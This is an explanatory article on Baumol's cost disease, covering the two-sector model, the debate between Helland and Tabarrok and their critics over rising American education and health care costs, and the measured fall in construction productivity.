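# Baumol's cost disease in education, health care and construction, and as a limit on growth from AI

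## Why costs rise where productivity does not

Baumol's cost disease, or the Baumol effect, is the rise in the relative cost of services that take about as much labour to produce as before, while other industries become more productive. It is named after the American economist William Baumol (1922–2017). When an hour's work in manufacturing yields more output, manufacturers can pay more for it, and employers elsewhere have to raise wages too or lose staff. A factory can cover the higher wages out of its extra output, but a school or an orchestra has little extra output, so its costs rise.

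American prices fit this pattern fairly well. *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2019) reports that the real price of a new car in 2016 was half its 1950 level, while the real price of maintaining a car had risen by 75 percent. Economists call an industry like car making, where labour productivity (output per hour worked) grows quickly, a progressive sector, and an industry like car repair, where it grows slowly, a stagnant sector. Education and health care are the usual examples of stagnant sectors, and construction is sometimes included. More recently, economists have applied the same reasoning to how far artificial intelligence can speed up economic growth.

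### The string quartet

Baumol and Bowen (1966) developed the idea in *Performing Arts*, a study of why American theatre, opera, music and dance organisations were permanently short of money. They compiled historical records and gathered more than 29,000 questionnaires from audiences at 153 performances, but they needed hardly any of this data for their explanation. Output per hour in the American economy had grown by roughly 2 percent a year for half a century, but live performance offers little room to save labour because the performer's labour is itself the product. When car workers get a pay rise, higher productivity offsets some or all of it, whereas a pay rise for an orchestra goes straight into costs. The economist Peter Albin, reviewing the book, called its data fragmentary but thought the theoretical argument was strong enough without them.

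Baumol and Bowen used the example of a 45-minute Schubert quartet, which takes about three hours of labour to perform however well it is managed (the passage is reprinted in New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)*). Helland and Tabarrok calculate the labour cost of a similar piece, Beethoven's String Quartet No. 14, which took four players 40 minutes, or 2.66 hours of labour, in both 1826 and 2010. Between those years, the average hourly wage of an American production worker, adjusted for inflation, rose from $1.14 to $26.44. The labour for one performance therefore cost about $3 in 1826 and about $70 in 2010, or about 23 times as much. That is an average increase of 1.7 percent a year for 184 years, with no waste and no change in the music, and it is due entirely to the rise in what the players could have earned in other work.

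The example is a little too simple. Recordings have made music much cheaper to hear, though a recording is only a partial substitute for a concert. Live music has also gained from progress elsewhere. *Baumol's common cold* gives the example of Mozart's journey from Vienna to a performance in Frankfurt in 1790, which took six days and now takes about six hours. Baumol and Bowen concluded from their argument that the gap between what orchestras earn and what they spend would widen, but this forecast proved too pessimistic. Luksetich, in *Orchestras*, reviews later studies in which orchestras responded to the cost pressure by touring more, adding summer concerts and small-ensemble performances, and raising more from donors, so their deficits did not generally grow.

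### Two sectors and one wage

A year after the book, *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol 1967) turned the argument into a model of a whole economy. Its one essential premise is that whether an activity's productivity grows depends more on its technology than on its history. Manufacturers can cut the hours of work that go into an air conditioner because buyers don't care about them, but parents do care how many pupils share a teacher, and many treat class size as a measure of quality. Baumol acknowledged that the difference between the two kinds of activity is one of degree.

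The model has a stagnant sector (1) and a progressive sector (2). With L for the number of workers, Y for output, t for time, and a and b as constants:

Y₁ = aL₁

Y₂ = bL₂e^(rt)

Output per worker stays at a in the stagnant sector and grows at the rate r in the progressive one. Labour is the only cost. Workers can move between sectors, so both pay the same wage, and the wage keeps pace with productivity in the progressive sector: it starts at W and equals We^(rt) at time t. The cost of one unit of output is the wage bill over the number of units:

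C₁ = We^(rt)L₁ / aL₁ = We^(rt)/a

C₂ = We^(rt)L₂ / bL₂e^(rt) = W/b

Unit cost in the stagnant sector therefore grows at the rate r without limit, while unit cost in the progressive sector stays constant. The ratio of the two, (b/a)e^(rt), does not depend on the wage. If wages grew faster or slower than r, the general price level would change, but the relative cost of the stagnant service would still rise at the rate r.

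What this does to the wider economy depends on what people buy. Baumol considered a society that keeps the two outputs in fixed proportion, perhaps through subsidies, or because buyers of the stagnant service hardly respond to its price. Each worker in the progressive sector produces more every year and each worker in the stagnant sector does not, so the only way to hold the proportion is to move workers. The ratio L₁/L₂ has to grow as Ke^(rt), where K is its starting value. With a constant workforce L, this gives:

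L₁ = L × Ke^(rt) / (1 + Ke^(rt))

L₂ = L / (1 + Ke^(rt))

Growth of total output = r / (1 + Ke^(rt))

Over time, L₁ approaches the whole workforce, while L₂ and growth approach zero. The last expression equals r multiplied by L₂/L, so the economy grows at the progressive sector's rate times the share of workers still in that sector. Suppose r is 2 percent and one worker in five starts out in the stagnant sector.

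| Years elapsed | Workers in the stagnant sector | Growth of total output per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.6% |
| 50 | 40% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 65% | 0.7% |
| 200 | 93% | 0.1% |

Technology in the progressive sector improves by 2 percent in each of those years. But total output cannot exceed five times its starting level, because the stagnant sector employs one in five workers at the start and can at most employ all of them.

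The cost side of the model reduces to a piece of accounting that holds in any industry. Labour cost per unit is the hourly wage over output per hour, so, for small annual changes:

growth in unit labour cost = growth in wages − growth in labour productivity

If wages rise by 2 percent a year in every industry, unit labour costs stay flat in an industry whose productivity grows by 2 percent a year. They rise by 2 percent a year if productivity is flat, and by 3 percent if it falls by 1 percent a year. This arithmetic does not explain why productivity or wages change as they do.

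### How readily people substitute

Fixed proportions are an extreme case. People can respond to more expensive concerts by going to fewer of them. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this response as the percentage by which the quantity of one thing falls, relative to another, when its relative price rises by 1 percent. In Baumol's model the relative price of the stagnant service grows at rate r, so its relative quantity falls at rate σr, and spending on it relative to everything else changes at rate (1 − σ)r.

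When a sector's relative price rises, its expenditure share (the fraction of all spending that goes to it) rises if σ is below one and falls if σ is above one. If σ is one half, the 23-fold rise in the quartet's price leads people to buy about a fifth as many concerts relative to other goods, but the ratio of concert spending to other spending still rises nearly fivefold. If σ is exactly one, the fall in quantity cancels the rise in price, and the expenditure share does not change. If σ is two, the spending ratio falls to a twenty-third of what it was.

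In Baumol's examples, families kept paying higher college fees because a degree gave access to good jobs, but large, stately houses, whose running costs were mostly servants' wages, had almost disappeared. Hand-made furniture and fine pottery had become luxury goods.

Labour is the only cost in the model, so a sector's share of spending equals its share of workers. The elasticity therefore also determines growth. If it is below one, workers move into the stagnant sector and growth falls towards zero. If it is one, the split of workers stays constant and growth is steady. If it is above one, workers move into the progressive sector and growth rises towards r. Growth models of AI rely heavily on the case below one.

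As people get richer, they may also want to spend a larger share of their budget on schooling or medicine, whatever the price. Services grew from about 60 percent of the American economy in 1950 to about 80 percent in 2018, according to Helland and Tabarrok. That growth is consistent with both a low elasticity of substitution and a taste for services that rises with income, and the spending share alone is not enough to tell them apart.

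### Nordhaus's test

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, made the broadest early check on these predictions in *Baumol's Diseases* (2008). He used data on American industries from 1948 to 2001 to test whether those with slow productivity growth also had faster price rises and slower output growth, and whether the shift of activity towards them had slowed overall economic growth.

Relative prices clearly rose in industries with slower productivity growth. Each percentage point less productivity growth went with about one percentage point more price growth. The unit-cost identity makes this result likely but does not guarantee it. If workers in fast-improving industries had kept the gains as higher pay, or owners had kept them as higher profits, prices would have tracked productivity less closely. Competition seems to have passed most of the gains on to buyers, as the model assumes.

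Real output in the stagnant industries fell relative to the rest, so Americans did substitute, and assuming fixed proportions overstates the drag on growth. Nordhaus still found that the rising share of stagnant sectors had tended to lower overall productivity growth in the second half of the twentieth century. A calculation by the economist Dietrich Vollrath, which Helland and Tabarrok cite, shows that the shift towards slower-improving industries cut American productivity growth from 0.5 to 0.4 percent a year between 2000 and 2015. That is a reduction of a fifth, whereas growth in the model falls towards zero.

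Measurement is the weak point in this evidence. Statisticians usually calculate an industry's real output by adjusting its revenue with a price index. If the index misses an improvement in quality, such as a quicker recovery from a heart operation, it overstates price growth and understates productivity growth by the same amount. Such errors alone produce a negative correlation between price growth and productivity growth, and they are most likely in services. David Cutler, a health economist at Harvard, raised a related doubt in Chicago Booth Review's *Diagnosing William Baumol's Cost Disease*, a collection of economists' opinions. He wrote that the rule is true of sectors without technological change, but that health care has a lot of it.

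Comparing industries also cannot show why productivity lags in any one of them. The cause could be bad regulation or weak competition rather than the nature of the work, and the price data would look the same. Helland and Tabarrok's later tests, which cover more industries and control for regulation, are relevant to this question.

### Costlier and still affordable

Baumol's 1967 article on American cities concluded that the cost of schools, police and hospitals would keep rising and that nobody could stop it. *Baumol's Cost Disease in Times of Rising Income Inequality* (2022) summarises his later, less pessimistic view that a growing economy can spend an ever larger share of its income on health care and education and still have more of other things as well.

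In the model, if every worker stays in place, the stagnant sector keeps producing the same amount while the progressive sector produces more each year, so nobody has to give anything up. Helland and Tabarrok say that string quartets have become costlier but not less affordable. By their figures, a worker on the average wage had to work 2.66 hours to pay for the players' labour in both 1826 and 2010. Almost everything else that worker might want took fewer hours of work to buy by 2010, so the quartet looks expensive only by comparison.

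This is right about society as a whole, but public services face an extra difficulty. If a school system's costs rise with wages, its budget must grow as fast as wages just to maintain the same level of service, and voters have to agree to that increase every year.

The argument holds for individuals only if their pay has risen along with everyone else's. In 2019 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, objected to Helland and Tabarrok that the Baumol effect cannot make anything less affordable, whereas college and medical care plainly had become so for many Americans. He withdrew the objection a week later, with an example. In 1960 a factory worker makes ten widgets an hour and earns $10, a farmer also earns $10 an hour, and a violin concert costs $10. By 2010 the factory worker makes a hundred widgets an hour and earns $50, and the concert costs $50. The farmer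 still earns $10 an hour, so a concert now takes five hours of farm work instead of one.

In Baumol's model this cannot happen, since the farmer would leave for the factory until farm pay caught up. Alexander argued that something like it had happened anyway, and that if median pay had kept pace with American productivity, it would have been around $100,000 a year, enough to make tuition and health insurance manageable. But if most workers' wages have lagged, schools and hospitals have had less of a wage increase to match, and the Baumol effect on their costs ought to be smaller. Alexander pressed that objection too, and did not withdraw it. The two points are compatible only if pay has risen for the people schools and hospitals hire, mostly graduates, and stagnated for many of the people who pay the bills.

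### Two meanings of "cost disease"

Alexander also uses "cost disease" differently from Helland and Tabarrok. In economics, Gray (2018) defines it in the *New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* as the tendency of costs and prices to rise in sectors that cannot easily absorb new technology, relative to sectors that can. This definition includes the cause. On Slate Star Codex, and in much public argument since, the term means any large and lasting rise in the real cost of a service without a matching rise in quality, whatever the cause. In that sense, the Baumol effect is one possible explanation, along with overstaffing, monopoly, regulation and bad management.

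Helland and Tabarrok avoid the term "cost disease" for the narrow sense, because they don't see a price rise caused by progress elsewhere as a disease. They also propose a way to tell the Baumol effect from the effects of waste or regulation. If waste or regulation raises a price, people should buy less, but if the Baumol effect raises it, they are also richer and may well buy more. This test is useful but far from conclusive. The Baumol effect can also reduce purchases, as it did when stately houses vanished, and people whose incomes are rising for any reason may buy more of a service even though waste has raised its price.

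The unit-cost identity gives a stricter test of whether the Baumol effect explains a rise in costs. If a service takes as many hours as before, the effect can raise its real labour cost only as fast as the real pay of comparable workers elsewhere. When costs have risen faster than that, the explanation has to come from within the sector. Either each unit now takes more hours, the sector's pay has risen faster than comparable pay elsewhere, or something other than labour has become more expensive.

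## How much of the rise in education and health care costs the Baumol effect explains

Much of the recent argument over whether education and health care fit the Baumol effect goes back to a 2017 Slate Star Codex essay by Scott Alexander. By his figures, real spending per American school pupil grew about 2.5 times in forty years, while the average reading score of high school students rose from 285 to 287. He put the cost of a year of college at around $2,000 in 1980 and $20,000 in 2017, adjusted for inflation, and health spending at about five times its 1970 level. The average worker's yearly spending on health insurance rose from ten days' pay in 1960 to sixty in 2017. Alexander asked whether a poor parent would rather have a 2016 school, or a 1975 school and $5,000 a year.

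Alexander's tenfold figure for college looks much too high. Helland and Tabarrok give inflation-adjusted prices for tuition, room and board that only somewhat more than double between 1980 and 2015. Some of that increase occurred because students at public colleges covered a larger share of the cost, about 50 percent in 2000 and nearly 75 percent in 2015, so tuition rose faster than the cost of teaching. Alexander's school and health figures hold up better. Americans live longer than they did in 1960, but he guessed from Dutch studies, with many apologies for the method, that the extra health spending had added only about one year of life.

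Alexander first considered the Baumol effect but set it aside because the pay of teachers, professors, nurses and doctors seemed to have grown slowly or not at all. He then went through eight other explanations without reaching an answer: misleading inflation statistics, buyers who can't judge what they are paying for, inefficient government, regulation, fear of lawsuits, a lower tolerance for risk, higher charges to cover people who don't pay, and growing pensions and benefits. Several seemed partly right, but there was evidence against most of them. For example, private schools are usually not much cheaper than public ones, and the cost of veterinary care has risen as fast as that of human medicine, although vets face much less regulation.

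### Helland and Tabarrok's answer

The economist John Cochrane (2019) quotes Tabarrok as saying he had assumed that regulation, bureaucracy, monopoly and the Baumol effect would each explain some of the rise, but concluded that "it's almost all Baumol effect".

Real school spending per pupil rose by a factor of about 5.5, from $2,311 in 1950 to $12,673 in 2013. Spending on instruction per teacher, nine-tenths of which is pay and benefits, rose by a factor of 2.6, from $33,875 to $88,626. Schools also hired more teachers per pupil. Helland and Tabarrok show that these two changes account for almost all of the increase in spending per pupil.

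College accounts show little sign of growing bloat. Administration stayed at about 16 percent of spending at public colleges from 1980 to 2014. The share spent on running buildings and equipment, which should include the cost of amenities such as climbing walls and lazy rivers, fell from 9 to 7 percent. Costs also rose at similar rates in schools, which are mostly local government monopolies, and in colleges, which compete for students, so it is hard to attribute the trend to too little competition in one and too much in the other.

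Inflation-adjusted health spending per person rose from $1,185 in 1960 to $10,363 in 2016. Over those years, physicians' real incomes tripled and the number of physicians per head more than doubled. The same was true of nurses. Helland and Tabarrok accept that American health care is wasteful, but they distinguish a high level of waste from a rising one. If administration had been a tenth of health costs in 1950 and had driven most of the growth since, it would now make up 82 percent of all health spending. Malpractice payments are about $4 billion a year, out of $3.3 trillion in total health spending.

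Their broader test covers 139 American industries from 1987 to 2016. For each industry, they compared the change in real prices with the growth of total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour, capital and other inputs. Prices rose most where productivity grew least, as Nordhaus had found with older data. They also measured regulation by the amount of text in the Code of Federal Regulations that applies to each industry, and found little relation between regulation and price growth. Market concentration had only a weak link with prices, which disappeared when they left out tobacco and petroleum products.

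The regulation result is less damaging to the rival theory than it seems, because a count of federal rules misses some of the regulation that matters most in these two sectors, such as state licensing of doctors and teachers. Helland and Tabarrok say that studying particular rules more closely would probably reveal important effects. They also name one clear exception to their account, the cost of building infrastructure in cities such as New York, which they attribute to labour contracts and legal obstacles.

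### Price and quantity

Hiring more teachers for the same number of pupils also raises a school's costs, but that is not the Baumol effect. Helland and Tabarrok mention the extra staff as a secondary cause, but their figures can be used to estimate roughly how much of the rise in costs comes from extra staff and how much from the Baumol effect.

Spending per pupil equals spending per teacher multiplied by everything else, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum. School spending rose 5.5-fold (a logarithm of 1.70) and spending per teacher rose 2.6-fold (0.96), so spending per teacher accounts for 57 percent of the rise on a logarithmic scale. The same calculation for health care uses physicians' incomes as a stand-in for the pay of all medical staff.

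| | Real spending | Pay | Everything else | Pay's share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schools, 1950–2013 | 5.5 times | 2.6 times | 2.1 times | 57% |
| Health care, 1960–2016 | 8.7 times | 3 times | 2.9 times | 51% |

Most of the rise in school costs that the Baumol effect doesn't explain comes from employing more staff per pupil. In health care, the number of physicians per person doubled, which accounts for about another third of the rise in costs.

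Both pay shares probably overstate the Baumol effect. The school figure includes textbooks and supplies, as well as any classroom aides' wages that schools count as instruction. Schools had almost no aides in 1970 but about one for every five teachers in 2015. In health care, physicians' incomes tripled while those of lawyers, dentists and pharmacists doubled. If lawyers' incomes are a fair guide to what physicians could have earned elsewhere, the Baumol effect explains a doubling of physicians' pay, or about 32 percent of the rise in health spending. The rest of the increase in their pay needs another explanation, such as limits on the number of doctors.

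Why people bought so much more schooling and medicine is a separate question. The economists Robert Hall and Charles Jones argue that an extra year of life is worth more to people who can live it comfortably, so richer societies will want to spend a growing share of their income on health, perhaps 30 percent or more by 2050. Helland and Tabarrok are sceptical, citing a study of American oil regions by Acemoglu, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, in which health spending rose by a smaller percentage than income when oil booms made people richer. But if income doesn't explain the extra doctors and nurses, some of the explanations on Alexander's list might.

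### The trouble with the pay data

In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, Alexander called the book's case "pretty convincing" but couldn't reconcile it with teachers' salaries. The statistical agency that supplied Helland and Tabarrok's figures on instructional spending also publishes data on these salaries. After inflation, they were only 6 percent higher than in 1970, while spending per pupil had more than doubled. By those figures, higher salaries explain less than a tenth of the rise in spending per pupil since 1970.

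His second post on Slate Star Codex added that salaries and benefits together fell as a share of school spending between 1990 and 2016. He also objected that Helland and Tabarrok ruled out college administrators as a cause because administration's share of spending was flat, but blamed teachers' pay because it had risen in dollars, even though instruction's share of school spending was flat too. When every part of a budget grows at about the same rate, any one part will appear to predict the total.

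Helland and Tabarrok's own figures have a similar gap. Between 1980 and 2007, staff per 100 pupils rose from 10 to 12.5 and real spending per pupil doubled, from $6,920 to $13,992, so spending per member of staff rose by about 62 percent. Helland and Tabarrok treat this as a rise in the price of the same resources. But salaries have barely moved since 1970 and can't explain it, so spending on benefits, or on things other than labour, must have grown a good deal.

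Much of the disagreement arises from looking at different periods. In Helland and Tabarrok's series, spending per teacher grew by far the fastest between 1950 and 1970 and much more slowly afterwards. The Baumol effect probably explains a large part of the rise in school costs in those twenty years, when productivity and wages were growing quickly across the economy. It explains much less of the later rise that Alexander was writing about.

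The evidence on doctors is weaker. Alexander found a chart that puts their average real income at about $130,000 in 1960 and $210,000 in 2005, with hardly any growth after 1975, but he couldn't trace its source. A rise of 60 percent, rather than a tripling, would account for only about a fifth of the growth in health spending. He noted that doctors' pay makes up only about 20 percent of that spending. And since licensing and a shortage of training places limit the number of doctors, he doubted that hospitals have to raise doctors' pay whenever wages rise elsewhere.

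Tabarrok replied in Marginal Revolution's *SlateStarCodex and Caplan* (2019) that very long trends never give conclusive answers, and compared the Baumol effect to a sea level that slowly rises under the tides. Alexander was understandably disappointed, because he was asking whether the wages had risen at all.

Helland and Tabarrok's own chart of incomes also shows that barbers and bus drivers have had essentially no increase in real income since 1960. Cutting hair is about as stagnant as work can be, and in Baumol's model barbers' wages should have kept up with everyone else's. Tabarrok's reply lists hair styling among the services that have become more expensive, but if barbers earn no more than they did in 1960, their wages can't be the reason.

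The effect now probably runs mainly through skilled labour. When Helland and Tabarrok sorted their 139 industries by productivity growth and by the share of workers with a college education, prices rose most in industries with the slowest productivity growth and the most graduates. Prices rose little in industries with fast productivity growth, even those that employed many graduates. Medicine and education fit this pattern well. Part of what Helland and Tabarrok call the Baumol effect is therefore a rise in graduates' pay relative to other people's, which depends on the number of graduates as well as on productivity elsewhere. They point out that training or admitting more skilled workers would reduce it.

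### Government money and old rules

Bryan Caplan, Tabarrok's colleague at George Mason University, accepted the book's facts but disagreed with its interpretation. He wrote on Econlib that he doubted the Baumol effect had caused even half of the rise in education and health care prices. Governments pay for much of both, and that spending has grown enormously. Caplan thought prices could easily be 50 percent lower if customers paid the full cost themselves, but he gave no estimate to support the figure.

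He also argued that regulation can keep pushing prices up even if it doesn't grow. Suppose a city caps rents at $500 in 1960, when no landlord charges that much. The cap does nothing at first, but it causes a worsening shortage as market rents rise above it. Similarly, a fixed rule that only doctors may do certain work becomes more expensive as doctors' pay rises, because hospitals can't switch to nurses.

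Tabarrok answered that government regulates cars heavily too, and their price has fallen. He wanted a hypothesis that data could refute. Caplan proposed that prices should have risen most in the industries where government pays the largest share, or where that share has grown the most. He expected the data to support this if larger industries were given more weight. They almost certainly would, but the result would depend largely on education and health care. Both also use a lot of skilled labour, so the test couldn't separate Caplan's explanation from the Baumol effect. The rise in veterinary prices counts against Caplan, because pet owners mostly pay for the care themselves.

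His point about fixed rules is sound, though, and doesn't really compete with the Baumol effect as an explanation. Rules that prevent a hospital from reorganising its work help to make medicine a stagnant sector, and so subject to the effect.

### Better medicine

These calculations treat health care as the same product in 1960 and 2016. *Are Medical Care Prices Still Declining?* (Dunn, Hall and Dauda 2022) uses more than 8,000 cost-effectiveness studies to estimate how much better new treatments are than the ones they replace. Official statistics show medical prices rising 0.53 percent a year relative to general inflation between 2000 and 2017. Adjusted for quality using its estimates, prices fell 1.33 percent a year relative to inflation, or about 20 percent over the whole period.

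The method puts a money value on health. With S₀ and S₁ for the cost of the old and new treatments, ΔH for the extra years of healthy life and V for the value of one such year, the quality-adjusted price index is:

P = (S₁ − V × ΔH) / S₀

*Productivity Growth in the U.S. Medical Care Sector* (Ackley, Dunn and colleagues, 2026) uses Sovaldi, a hepatitis C drug introduced in 2014, to show how accounting for health gains can change the measured price of care. Treatment cost $105,488, against $81,211 for the older drug interferon, and gave patients 1.12 more years of healthy life. Even at a low value of $50,000 a year, the extra health is worth $56,000. Subtracting that from the cost of Sovaldi makes its adjusted price 39 percent lower than interferon's, although the bill is 30 percent higher.

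For American health care as a whole, they estimate that quality-adjusted prices fell by about 1.3 percent a year relative to inflation between 2000 and 2019, and that productivity grew by about 1.7 percent a year. The official productivity figure for health care and social assistance is 0.16 percent. If their estimate is right, health care was not a stagnant sector in those years. But the estimate depends heavily on the value of a year of life and on how much of the gain in life expectancy came from medicine. Under other plausible assumptions, the change in adjusted prices ranges from a rise of 0.2 percent a year to a fall of 7.6 percent a year.

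The annual cost of treating a patient's condition still rose about 1.4 percent a year faster than inflation. Ackley and colleagues think new and more expensive technology was probably an important reason, which is a different mechanism from Baumol's. Helland and Tabarrok had doubted that technology could keep raising costs in medicine when it lowers them almost everywhere else.

### Wages and health spending in 23 countries

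*Baumol’s Cost Disease in Acute vs. Long-term Care* (Celebi, Hartwig and Sandqvist, 2024) avoids using medical price indexes, which are unreliable. It uses data from 23 OECD countries between 1971 and 2019 to test whether real health spending per person grows faster when real wages across the economy outpace labour productivity, as the Baumol effect implies.

Each additional percentage point of wage growth over productivity growth was associated with about 0.7 points more growth in health spending, and this relation held across thousands of combinations of control variables. It appeared even in acute care, which some economists had thought exempt from the Baumol effect, but it was stronger in long-term care, which uses less technology and where much of the work is personal attention.

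Celebi and colleagues caution that these are correlations. The test helps explain why health spending grew faster in some years and countries than in others, but not why it has risen for half a century, because wages can't outgrow productivity indefinitely and the gap between their growth rates averaged about zero in this sample. The size of the effect is also in dispute. The economist Carsten Colombier proposed an adjustment to the wage variable that shrinks the estimate roughly tenfold.

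### Recent spending and the prospect of AI

American health spending reached $5.3 trillion in 2024, or $15,474 per person and 18.0 percent of GDP, according to CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare. Spending grew by 7.2 percent that year before adjusting for inflation. The California Health Care Foundation's *National Health Spending Almanac* (2026) attributes the growth mainly to people using more care and getting more intensive treatment. CMS projects spending of $5.7 trillion for 2025, up another 7.3 percent, according to the American Hospital Association. CMS expects health prices to rise by only about 2.5 percent a year through 2026. Prices therefore account for roughly a third of current spending growth, and the Baumol effect can explain at most that share.

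Helland and Tabarrok thought the way to contain costs was to tie teaching and medicine to technologies that improve quickly. For example, by 2012 Virginia Tech was teaching introductory mathematics to 8,000 students a year in a former department store full of computers. Four instructors ran seven courses with 200 to 2,000 students each, and more students passed than before. An online course with 25,000 students and a completion rate of 5 to 15 percent has 1,250 to 3,750 finishers, compared with the 40 to 50 students in an average class at a large state university, though finishing a free course is not the same as earning a degree.

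Caplan expected AI to barely change education and to change health care only modestly. He argued that schools that depend on public money have little reason to cut costs, and that long-standing rules would hinder those that tried.

For AI to weaken the Baumol effect, a teacher or doctor has to serve more people per hour without lowering quality. Microsoft's October 2026 study in *Science* measured diagnostic accuracy, not how many patients a doctor can treat per hour. More accurate diagnosis would raise productivity as Ackley and colleagues define it, because patients would end up healthier. But if each patient still needs as much of a doctor's time, the cost of seeing the doctor will keep rising with doctors' pay.

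## Why construction costs rise when construction productivity falls

The Baumol effect raises construction costs even if construction productivity grows, as long as it grows more slowly than productivity elsewhere. According to official American figures, construction productivity has fallen since about 1970, which Baumol's model does not explain. A building of a given size and quality therefore seems to take more labour than it once did.

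Suppose real construction wages grow by 1 percent a year while output per hour falls by 1 percent a year. After fifty years, an hour of work costs 1.64 times as much and each building takes 1.65 times as many hours, so the labour cost of a building is 2.7 times as high. With flat productivity, it would be 1.64 times as high. Higher wages account for about half of the growth in labour cost (on a logarithmic scale), and the Baumol effect can explain at most that half.

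Alexander's 2017 essay on rising costs covered housing and subways as well as schools and hospitals. He estimated that real housing costs had risen about 50 percent in fifty years. New York's first subway lines, built around 1900, cost very roughly $100 million per kilometre in today's money, compared with $2.2 billion for the line that opened in 2017. Paris, Berlin and Copenhagen were building subways for about $250 million per kilometre, and Seoul for as little as $40 million.

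Alexander said he was very unsure about the historical figure, and his modern one looks too high. *Labor Productivity in Construction* (Potter, 2025) gives $2.5 billion per mile for the same New York line, or about $1.6 billion per kilometre. Even at that lower figure, the cost has risen about sixteenfold. The housing figure is harder to interpret because house prices include land. *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?* (D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023) reports that new American homes cost twice as much in real terms as in 1960, but that the cost of physically building a basic house rose by only 18 percent between 1985 and 2021.

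### The fall in measured productivity

*The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2022) finds from national accounts data that inflation-adjusted value added per construction worker was about 40 percent lower in 2020 than in 1970. A Goldman Sachs report, summarised in NAHB's *3 Major Factors Limiting American Construction Productivity* (2026), puts the fall at 30 percent between 1970 and 2024, while labour productivity in the whole economy more than doubled. The Goldman Sachs figure is probably smaller because it uses a different measure, not because productivity recovered, since official data show a further decline of 0.3 percent a year from 2019 to 2023.

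Before construction productivity began to fall, it grew faster than productivity in the rest of the economy during the 1950s and well into the 1960s. This fits poorly with Baumol's premise that an activity's technology determines whether its productivity grows, because builders put up much the same kinds of structures before and after 1970.

The measured fall in construction productivity depends heavily on the price index used to adjust construction spending for inflation. Until 1969 that index rose at the same rate as prices in general, about 2.4 percent a year. Since 1970 it has risen by 5.5 percent a year, against 3.4 percent for the whole economy. When Goolsbee and Syverson used the general price index instead, the fall disappeared and construction productivity grew almost as fast as productivity in the rest of the economy. Either the cost of producing buildings really did start rising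 faster than other prices around 1970, or the index began to overstate construction inflation.

There is little evidence for other explanations. Three separate counts of construction workers agree closely, and capital per worker grew slightly faster than in the rest of the economy. The prices of materials followed general inflation. Construction pay grew only 0.14 percentage points a year faster than pay elsewhere, less than a tenth of the 2.1-point gap between the two price indexes.

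The pay figure is consistent with the Baumol effect, since pay in Baumol's model rises equally in every sector and only productivity differs. Lesprom's *US construction labor productivity falls 30% from 1970 to 2024* cites Goldman Sachs's estimates that since 1965 productivity has fallen 0.6 percent a year in construction and risen 1.6 percent a year in the whole economy. The difference of 2.2 points is close to the gap in prices. If construction productivity had stayed flat, the difference would have been 1.6 points. By these figures, roughly three-quarters of the rise in construction's relative price would be expected in any sector with flat productivity, and the rest comes from the fall in productivity, though the figures don't explain why construction stagnated.

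### How much the price index misses

Counting houses avoids the price index. Goolsbee and Syverson found that American builders completed 2.63 single-family homes per worker a year in the early 1990s and 2.35 in the late 2010s. But homes got bigger, so the floor area completed per worker rose by about 0.5 percent a year, a quarter of the rate of productivity growth in the whole economy. According to Potter, a researcher at the Institute for Progress, a hundred square feet of housing took 85 hours of work to build in 1962 and takes about 86.5 hours now.

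Modern houses are better insulated than older ones, have more bathrooms and must withstand stronger winds and earthquakes. The price index may miss some of these improvements. *Reexamining Lackluster Productivity Growth in Construction*, by the Federal Reserve Board economists Garcia and Molloy (2025), looks for the largest error of this kind that the evidence allows.

They first used a builders' cost guide to price a house with a fixed specification, down to the kitchen countertops. Its cost rose about as fast as the official index, which suggests no error. They then estimated how much buyers pay for energy efficiency and for higher overall quality. Better energy efficiency added only about 0.2 points a year to the value of new homes. Even if every home built in the 1980s had been of low quality and every home built in the 2010s of high quality, the improvement would have added about 0.6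 points a year. Finally, they assumed that the features missing from the data mattered as much as the recorded ones, such as size and number of bathrooms. This gave the largest estimate of the error, 0.8 points a year.

If these errors apply across the whole industry, then together with smaller allowances for other problems they lower measured productivity growth by less than three-quarters of a percentage point a year. Correcting for this makes construction productivity roughly flat between 1987 and 2019. The price index could therefore explain the measured fall since the late 1980s, but it almost certainly doesn't explain the lack of growth.

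*Fragmentation and Turnover Hold Back Labor Productivity* (Nour 2026) describes productivity as flat in single-family construction but rising in apartment construction at a rate similar to the broader economy's. Studies of individual tasks disagree about whether productivity rose. One that Garcia and Molloy cite found an average gain of 31 percent across 200 tasks between 1976 and 1998, whereas Potter found no average gain in 40 tasks between 1954 and 2003. If the first study is right, builders got better at many separate tasks without getting much better at producing whole buildings, perhaps because each building came to involve more work or more waiting.

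### Small projects and small builders

Potter thinks much of the problem comes from the nature of construction work. Every site has its own shape, soil and weather, and the United States has around 20,000 authorities that issue building permits. Americans buy about 15 million cars a year but only about a million new single-family homes, so builders have less chance to lower costs by repeating the same operation. This argument is close to Baumol's reasoning. It explains slow productivity growth well, but is less able to explain why productivity grew quickly before 1970.

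D'Amico and colleagues trace homes built per construction worker back to 1900. The number was flat until the mid-1930s, rose steeply until about 1970 and then dropped. During that rise, it often grew faster than the number of cars built per car worker. The largest builders of the 1960s put up many thousands of homes on single tracts of more than 5,000 acres.

They attribute part of the reversal to land-use regulation, which spread at about the time productivity began to fall. In their model, a large project is less likely to get a permit than a small one, so builders propose smaller projects. A manager can supervise two projects of 100 houses more easily than 100 projects of two houses, so firms stay small too. Small firms have fewer houses over which to spread the cost of a new technology, so they invest less in it.

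Builders are small. Firms with fewer than five employees account for two-fifths of the jobs in single-family construction, compared with 2 percent in manufacturing. Homebuilders with at least 500 employees produce four times as many homes per worker as those with fewer than 20. D'Amico and colleagues calculate that if firm size causes half of this difference, homebuilders would be about 60 percent more productive with manufacturing's mix of firm sizes. But that share is assumed, and large firms may build more homes per worker because they do more of the easy work, such as repeating a few designs on open land.

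The direct evidence on regulation is weaker. Moving from rules like Atlanta's to rules like San Francisco's is associated with a drop of just over 5 percent in revenue per construction worker. A 40 percent fall would take about ten such steps. Revenue may understate the loss of productivity, since builders in strict areas can often charge more. Garcia and Molloy, who measured floor area instead, also found that productivity grew more slowly in metropolitan areas with tighter rules, and that slower growth was most strongly linked to delays in approving permits. But all the local characteristics they considered, including regulation, explained only about a quarter of the differences between areas.

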